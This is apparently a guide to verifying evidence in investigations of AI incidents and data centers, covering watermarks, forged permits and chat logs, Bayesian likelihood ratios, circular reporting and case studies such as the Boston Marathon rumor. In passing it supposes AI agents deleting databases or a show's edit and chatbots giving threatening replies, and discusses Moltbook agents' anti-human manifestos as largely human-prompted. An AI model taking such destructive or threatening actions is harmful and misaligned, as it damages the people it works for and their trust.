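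Gemini can check an image for SynthID, a watermark that Google adds to images its AI generates or edits. If Gemini finds one, the image very likely passed through Google's AI. A negative result is weak evidence that an image isn't AI-generated, since most other generators don't use SynthID and editing can damage a watermark.

### Permits and leaked memos

A fake permit needs a believable file number, the right form and the name of an official who held the post on that date. Image generators can now produce convincing text, but copying a genuine permit and changing a number is easier. The best check is to get the agency's copy from its website or through a public records request, and compare every page with the suspect version.

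The figures can also expose a careless edit, because they have to agree with each other and with the site. Google's Omaha permit lists the total water flow for its cooling towers. A forger who doubled that flow to make the data center look bigger would also have to change the number or size of the towers, and a satellite image would then contradict the document.

Leaked memos are harder to check because there is no public original. An investigator can compare the memo's wording, job titles and layout with authentic documents, but a forger can copy those from the same documents. Specific facts are more useful. If a memo gives the date of an unannounced model release, and the release happens on that date, the author probably had inside knowledge. Even then, someone may have inserted a false paragraph into a real memo.

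The company can confirm or deny that a memo is genuine, but it has an interest in the answer. A refusal to comment doesn't show whether the memo is real. A denial of one sentence is more informative than a general statement that the memo is "inaccurate", because it suggests that the rest may be genuine.

### Why chats and logs are so easy to forge

Text lacks most of the features that expose fake pictures, such as shadows, hands and a background that can be compared with satellite images. Anyone can fake a chat screenshot without an image generator by changing the words on the page with a browser's built-in tools and then taking a real screenshot. The fonts and buttons will be perfect because the app rendered them, and an AI-image detector will find nothing because no AI made the image.

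Detectors of AI-written text don't help identify fake chat transcripts either, since genuine chatbot replies are also AI-written. A forger can ask the same chatbot to write a threatening or deceptive reply, then paste it under a different question, so the style will match the model's. The text alone can't show whether the chatbot gave that reply in that conversation.

The content of a chat transcript rarely shows whether it is fake, because chatbots sometimes produce strange replies. An outsider's best check is still a share link, if the user provides one.

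An agent's log is also plain text, but a long one is harder to fake convincingly. The times must be in order, each command must produce the right result, and later commands must fit the changes that earlier ones made. A forger could use a language model to keep these details consistent, but could not easily change other companies' records. If a log shows that an agent deleted a database at 14:05, the hosting company should have a record of the request, and customers should have seen errors from about that time. Hugging Face made this kind of comparison when it matched the intruders' logs to its own.

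### Moltbook and human-written "AI" posts

A genuine post may also not have been written by its supposed author. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, attracted worldwide attention because its agents seemed to be claiming consciousness, founding religions and writing manifestos against humanity. Many readers took the posts as evidence of what AI agents do when people leave them alone.

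*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) examined when the accounts posted. Agents running by themselves tended to check the site at regular intervals, while a person's prompts interrupted the pattern. The study measured irregularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a coefficient of about 0.18. Gaps of 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 14 hours have the same average but give a coefficient of about 1.4, which suggests that a person was involved.

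The posts that became famous came overwhelmingly from accounts with strong signs of direct human prompting. A platform outage gave the researchers a separate test of which accounts were autonomous, because every agent needed its operator to log it in again afterwards. Accounts that had seemed autonomous responded differently from those that had seemed human-operated, which supports the researchers' classification.

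Timing is indirect evidence. A person could schedule their own posts at regular intervals, and an autonomous agent might post irregularly in response to events. The account operators would have better records of what they told their agents to write.

Other research on Moltbook shows how easy it is to overlook the question of authorship. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found one account with 6,384 posts in 15 days, or about one every three and a half minutes. That rate strongly suggests that a program was posting, but a person could have dictated the text. The study acknowledges that it did not verify that every account was non-human.

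Writing style can help link posts to an account. In *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026), a program identified the author of Moltbook posts 89.6% of the time, compared with 45.8% for Reddit posts. If an agent's most dramatic post reads unlike all its others, an investigator has reason to ask whether a person wrote it. A matching style is weaker evidence that the agent acted on its own, because it would probably write in the same style if its owner told it what to post.

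### Calling true evidence fake

As fakes become common, people accused of wrongdoing can more easily dismiss genuine evidence as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this advantage the liar's dividend. Brumfiel reports that Jake Godin of Bellingcat expects governments to dismiss real satellite images this way. Korda worries that a government might also answer a real image of a bombed school with a fake one that shows military tunnels underneath.

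In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether politicians gain support by falsely calling true stories misinformation. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned about real misconduct by politicians and read made-up responses to it. Falsely calling the story misinformation raised support for the politician more than apologizing or staying silent did. The false claims worked against written reports but largely failed against video.

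The experiments concerned politicians, so the effect may differ for AI companies. They also took place before convincing AI video became widely available, and people may now doubt video more. Still, the result is worrying for investigators of AI incidents because most of their evidence is text.

A false denial is easiest to refute when several parties recorded the same thing. xAI could not plausibly have called the photographs of its Southaven turbines fake, because its own consultants had reported similar numbers of turbines to the regulator. A user with a genuine screenshot of a chatbot's threat would find a denial much harder to refute. If the company says the screenshot is fake and the share link no longer works, the only evidence that could prove the user right may be on the company's servers.

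## Combining evidence and avoiding known errors

Investigators usually have several pieces of evidence, such as a thermal image, a neighbor's complaint and a maintenance log, none of which settles a claim alone. They have to decide how much confidence the evidence justifies together. Counting sources is a poor way to decide, because ten sources may all repeat one person's mistake.

### Likelihood ratios

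The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | claim is true) / P(evidence | claim is false)

Suppose someone claims that a data hall has started operating, and a satellite image shows its fans moving. If fans appear to move in 80% of images of working halls and in 20% of images of halls that haven't opened, where crews may be testing equipment, the image supports the claim with a likelihood ratio of 80 / 20 = 4.

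To combine evidence, an investigator starts with the odds before seeing any of it and multiplies by each likelihood ratio. Suppose the odds are even, or 1 to 1, and the investigator also has electricity records and a customer's announcement, each of which favors the claim 4 to 1. If the three sources are independent, the result is:

1 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64

Odds of 64 to 1 are a probability of 64/65, or about 98%. But if all three sources repeat one original, they count as one source, so the odds are only 4 to 1, or 80%, and the chance of being wrong is about 13 times as high.

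Two sources can also share a weakness without copying each other. For example, a test of the fans would explain both the satellite image and a neighbor's report of a new hum, so the neighbor's report adds less than its own likelihood ratio suggests. A customer's announcement adds more than the neighbor's report because a fan test wouldn't cause one.

The starting odds also matter. If the claim started with a 1% chance of being true, three independent sources at 4 to 1 would raise it to only 39%. The ratios are usually judgments, so the calculation is worth repeating with more cautious ones. At 2 to 1 each, the same three sources turn even odds into 8 to 1, or 89%.

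### Tracing each source to its origin

Circular reporting occurs when a claim seems to gain support because several outlets repeat it, though they all got it from the same source. To test for it, an investigator traces each account to its primary source and counts the distinct sources. Comparing wording, figures and mistakes also helps, because two accounts with the same unusual error probably share a source even if neither names it.

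For example, four recent articles in three languages about US restrictions on satellite images count, for now, as one source. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) reported on 29 November that the US government had asked private companies to limit their images of the region. It cites a New York Times opinion piece of 11 November by the analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs. Abdel-Ghani (2026), in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*, had already presented the newspaper's work as a revelation, and NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) also credits the New York Times. Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) made similar claims the day after Militarnyi, so an investigator should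 treat it as another repeat until its source is known.

The story also changed as it spread. Militarnyi describes Kevin O'Connell as a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, while NEWSru.co.il calls him its head. Abdel-Ghani's headline credits the New York Times with the claim that Washington blocked the pictures to hide the impact of its strikes. Militarnyi attributes the request to fears that Iran would use them to target US troops.

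Better evidence comes from Planet Labs, which received the request. It told customers on 4 April that the US government had asked all satellite image providers to withhold pictures of the conflict area, as Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters. A spokesperson gave the text of the email to Columbia Journalism Review for *Blind Spots* (2026). These two reports also share an origin, but it is firsthand. Vantor, a competitor, said it had received no explicit request, so the claim that all providers were asked is weaker than the claim that Planet was.

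According to AFP's *L’UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026), the European Union announced in July that it would delay its own satellite images of the Gulf of Oman at the request of the United States. This partly independent evidence makes Planet's account more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

### The Boston Marathon bombing, 2013

Investigators can reach a false conclusion even if nobody forges anything. Three days after bombs killed three people at the Boston Marathon, the FBI released grainy pictures of two suspects. Within hours, Twitter users, including a former classmate, wrote that one suspect looked like Sunil Tripathi, a university student who had been missing for a month.

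Starbird, Maddock and colleagues (2014), in *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes*, traced how the accusation spread. Until 2 a.m. people posted one to three tweets a minute linking Tripathi, who had died weeks before the bombing, to the attack. Most of these tweets were speculative. Two users then wrote that Boston police had identified him, and one of them cited the police radio scanner. Between 2:40 and 3 a.m. the number of false tweets per ten minutes rose from 40 to 4,690. Some established news outlets also repeated the claim. Shortly before 7 a.m. the FBI named the real suspects, two brothers.

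The first mistake was to treat a resemblance as an identification. If one young man in 1,000 looked that much like the figure in the picture, and 300,000 young men lived in and around Boston, about 300 of them would match. Even with a likelihood ratio of 1,000, the odds would be roughly 300 to 1 against any particular one of them being the person pictured.

The second error was to accept the scanner claim without a recording. Alexis Madrigal of The Atlantic later listened to the scanner audio and found no mention of Tripathi. The other name in the tweets, "Mike Mulugeta", seems to have come from an officer spelling a surname with "M as in Mike". Anyone who had asked for the recording or called the police could have avoided repeating the names.

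*Characterizing Online Rumoring Behavior Using Multi-Dimensional Signatures* (Maddock, Starbird and colleagues, 2015) later compared four rumors about the bombing, using measures that included the variety of the tweets' wording and the number of different websites they linked to. Thousands of posts with nearly the same wording and the same few links are probably copies.

### The Al-Ahli hospital explosion, 2023

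On 17 October 2023 an explosion hit the grounds of Al-Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza City. Early reports by the New York Times, CNN and others cited Gaza's health ministry, which blamed an Israeli strike. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *The future of visual investigations, if we can’t trust our eyes*, visual investigations then contradicted one another, and several contained errors or reached no conclusion. Newsrooms published amendments and editors' notes.

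The first reports gave prominence to an accusation from a party to the war before anyone had checked it. Reporting the explosion as confirmed and the cause as unknown would have avoided this error.

Some later analyses made a different mistake. Several newsrooms used a video of an object bursting in the sky shortly before the explosion, and took the object to be a rocket from Gaza that broke up and fell on the hospital. The New York Times compared that footage with other videos and concluded that the object had come from Israel and burst about two miles from the hospital. The burst was probably unrelated to the explosion. The newsrooms would have caught the error if they had worked out the object's path from several cameras before linking it to the explosion.

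Removing that video didn't show that Israel was responsible. Human Rights Watch concluded in November 2023 that the evidence pointed to a misfired rocket of a kind Palestinian armed groups use, but it could not examine fragments of the weapon and called for a full investigation.

### China's nuclear tunnels, 2011

Students at Georgetown University, led by the former Pentagon official Phillip Karber, spent three years studying the tunnels where China's army keeps nuclear missiles, using Chinese military journals, news reports, blogs and satellite images. The tunnels were real, and Chinese state media had already described a network of about 5,000 kilometers. But the study suggested that China might have as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads, when most outside estimates were no higher than a few hundred.

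The study wrongly inferred the number of weapons from the size of the tunnels. Long tunnels may hold many missiles, or a few that the army moves around so that an enemy can't find them. Critics also objected to the study's sources for warhead numbers. Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, traced the high figures to an internet post from the 1990s.

Tracing the number back would have exposed that weakness before publication. Another check was whether China had made enough plutonium and enriched uranium for 3,000 warheads, and outside experts thought it had not. In 2020 the Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 200s of warheads. Estimating the number of chips in a data hall from its floor area requires a similar leap, and the estimate can be checked against chip sales.

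### Confirmation bias and selective evidence

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, notice and believe evidence that fits what one already thinks. Someone who has heard that a missing student looks like a suspect will see the likeness more easily than someone who sees the two faces among 50 others.

The best controlled evidence that background information biases investigators comes from digital forensics, in which examiners search seized computers. Nina Sunde and Itiel Dror (2021) gave 53 examiners the same evidence file but different background stories. Examiners whose story hinted that the suspect was innocent recorded the fewest traces of wrongdoing. Even examiners given the same story often disagreed about what they had found. The case was invented and the examiners were not open-source investigators, but they were professionals doing similar work. Open-source investigators usually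 know what a company is accused of before they open the first image, so they are at least as exposed to this bias.

Genuine evidence can also mislead if an interested party selected it. During the 2026 war, Iranian state-affiliated media published satellite images of damage to US bases. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) describes how Washington Post reporters located 128 of these images and checked 109 against free European ones. The comparisons suggested that the images were real. But Iran had reason to publish only the hits, so the images couldn't show what share of its strikes succeeded.

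The reporters therefore also searched older Planet images and found ten damaged or destroyed structures that were missing from Iran's pictures. In total, they counted 217 damaged structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 sites. This count is better than one based only on Iran's selection, but it is still a minimum.

Collections of AI incidents have the same problem. A thousand incidents can show what kinds of failure occur, but not how often they occur per million uses.

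### When finding nothing counts as evidence

A failed search counts against a claim only if the search would probably have succeeded had the claim been true. The likelihood ratio makes this exact:

likelihood ratio = P(finding nothing | claim is true) / P(finding nothing | claim is false)

Suppose someone claims that a turbine is running, but a sharp thermal image of its stack shows no heat. If such images miss a running turbine 5% of the time and never show heat from a cold one, the likelihood ratio is 0.05 / 1. If the odds were even before the image, they fall to 1 to 20, or about a 5% chance that the turbine is running.

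Finding nothing is weak evidence of absence when the search could easily have missed its target. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. If a reported data center had a 54% chance of being missing from the list even though it existed, its absence would lower a 50% probability that it exists to about 35%. For a deliberately hidden site, absence from the list would be almost no evidence against its existence.

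Analysts sometimes interpret every result as support for their theory. If an analyst takes both visible construction and an empty field as signs of a secret data center, neither can be evidence for it. Analysts can prevent this error by writing down beforehand what result would count against the theory.

### Losing access to images and platforms

An investigator who finds no image of a site should also ask whether someone has withheld it. Planet has more than 200 satellites and can photograph most of the Earth's land about once a day, which no other commercial company matches. Open-source teams had used satellite images to investigate a strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, that killed about 175 people, according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026). In 2026 Planet then restricted its images of the region in stages:

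| Date | What Planet did |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Held back new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones for four days |
| 11 March | Extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran |
| 4 April | Withheld images indefinitely, going back to 8 March |
| Early July | Reopened about 250,000 images taken since 9 March |

The July figure comes from *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (Кенер, 2026). SatNews (2026) described the restrictions as lifted, but Militarnyi wrote in November that access was only partly restored. Vantor also imposed limits, under what it called its own long-standing policies.

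The Gulf states include the United Arab Emirates, where Khazna is building its Ajman data center, and Bahrain, where Iran said it had hit an Amazon data center. Delays in releasing satellite images do little harm to checks on construction, because an image released four months late still shows how far the building had progressed when it was taken. Delays do much more harm after a strike. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told Columbia Journalism Review that the first 24 to 72 hours matter most, because people are still disputing what happened.

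US law lets the government order satellite companies to withhold images, a power known as shutter control. The government has never formally used this power. Planet complied with a request, without an order, and satellite companies have a strong reason to comply with such requests because the US government is their largest customer. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, accepts the argument for a two-week delay but doubts that an indefinite one makes troops safer. O'Connell pointed out that Chinese and other competitors quickly offered pictures of the same places. The House Intelligence Committee has since asked for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government.

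Free satellite images have also become less dependable. Williams (2026) found in *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank* that Europe's Sentinel images of these areas appeared about 24 hours late. A week later, an EU spokesperson told AFP that "restrictive measures" were in force but would not confirm where. In the United States, the Trump administration has defunded the next Landsat mission.

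Reporters found substitutes, buying images from Airbus, which charges in the low hundreds of dollars per image, or from resellers in Australia, South Korea and Germany. Bellingcat mapped damage with radar data from Sentinel-1, which works at night and through cloud. But radar can't identify a small generator, and a group that can afford one commercial image a month may not be able to afford ten. Investigators who rely on one company should find a second in another country before they need it.

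Social media has become harder to study as well. Starbird and colleagues collected 10.6 million tweets through a free connection that Twitter offered to programmers. The company, now called X, ended free access to most of that data in 2023. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, which researchers used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. An investigator who finds few posts about an incident today may be finding few only because the platforms limit what they can search.

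### Checks to build into an investigation

**A second analyst working blind** receives the same images without the company's claim or the first analyst's answer. If each analyst misjudges one image in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about the same image once in 100. The gain is smaller when the image causes the mistake, for example because a roof hides a turbine from both analysts. It helps to ask the second analyst an open question. Asking "What kind of equipment is this?" might have exposed Epoch AI's misidentification of the cooling equipment at Fairwater sooner than asking "Is 1.5 GW right?"

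**A written list of rival explanations** shows which evidence can separate them. For the missing season of the Swedish reality show, it might begin like this:

| Possible evidence | An AI agent deleted it | A person deleted it | The storage failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edit is gone | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| The log contains a delete command | Expected | Expected | Unlikely |
| The command came from an account only the agent used | Expected | Unlikely | Unlikely |

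The lost edit attracted all the attention, but it fits every explanation equally well. Only the account that ran the command would show whether the agent or a person was behind it. Listing explanations this way doesn't cure bias. Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel (2019) tested a formal version of the method on 50 intelligence analysts. They found mixed evidence that it reduced confirmation bias, and signs that it could make judgments less consistent. The list is probably most useful for deciding what to look for next.

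**Graded confidence** tells readers how sure the investigator is. Words alone are a poor guide. In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed to write that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility", and one of them, Sherman Kent, later found that his colleagues had meant anything from 20% to 80%. US intelligence agencies now attach numbers to such words:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
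| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Each part of a finding needs its own confidence grade. In Memphis, more than 15 of xAI's turbines were almost certainly running during the thermal-imaging flight. It is perhaps very likely that more than 15 were also running a few days earlier, when the mayor said otherwise. The images provide almost no evidence about whether anyone meant to mislead the mayor.

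**Published methods** let other people repeat the work. OHCHR and UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center argue that consistent methods make findings more accurate and help judges assess the investigation. For a data center, investigators should publish the image dates, counts, formula and assumptions so that a critic can change one and see how the result changes.

**Corrections** should appear wherever the mistake did and state what was wrong. They seldom spread as widely as the mistake. Starbird and colleagues counted 22,819 tweets that spread the false claim about Tripathi and 4,485 that corrected it. For another rumor, about a girl supposedly killed while running the marathon, false tweets outnumbered corrections by 44 to 1.

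### Harm from publishing

Tripathi's family was using social media to search for him when strangers began calling him a terrorist. The family received so many abusive messages that they took down their search page. Reddit, where some users had promoted the theory, later apologized. No correction could undo the harm, so an accusation against a named person needs stronger evidence than one against a large company, and the accused should have a chance to reply before publication.

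In many AI investigations, naming an individual adds nothing. Readers need to know that an agent deleted a database and who operated it, but rarely which junior engineer approved its access. In her essay for PITG, Pérez de Acha distinguishes naming a commander responsible for a documented atrocity from publishing a private person's address or daily routine. She also warns against exploiting people who posted something in grief or anger, or in a group they thought was private. Someone whose chatbot conversation went wrong during a crisis may have shared it under similar circumstances. An investigator can ask permission and remove identifying details before publishing the conversation.

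Publishing details of a site can also be dangerous, particularly in wartime. US officials feared that Iran was choosing targets from commercial images, although Columbia Journalism Review reported in May that there was no evidence Iran had used any from American companies. A data center's address is usually public, but a labeled picture of its substations and backup generators would be more useful to an attacker. In a conflict zone, investigators can publish the finding at once and hold back the exact layout until the danger has passed. In the meantime, they can let another researcher check the full evidence privately.
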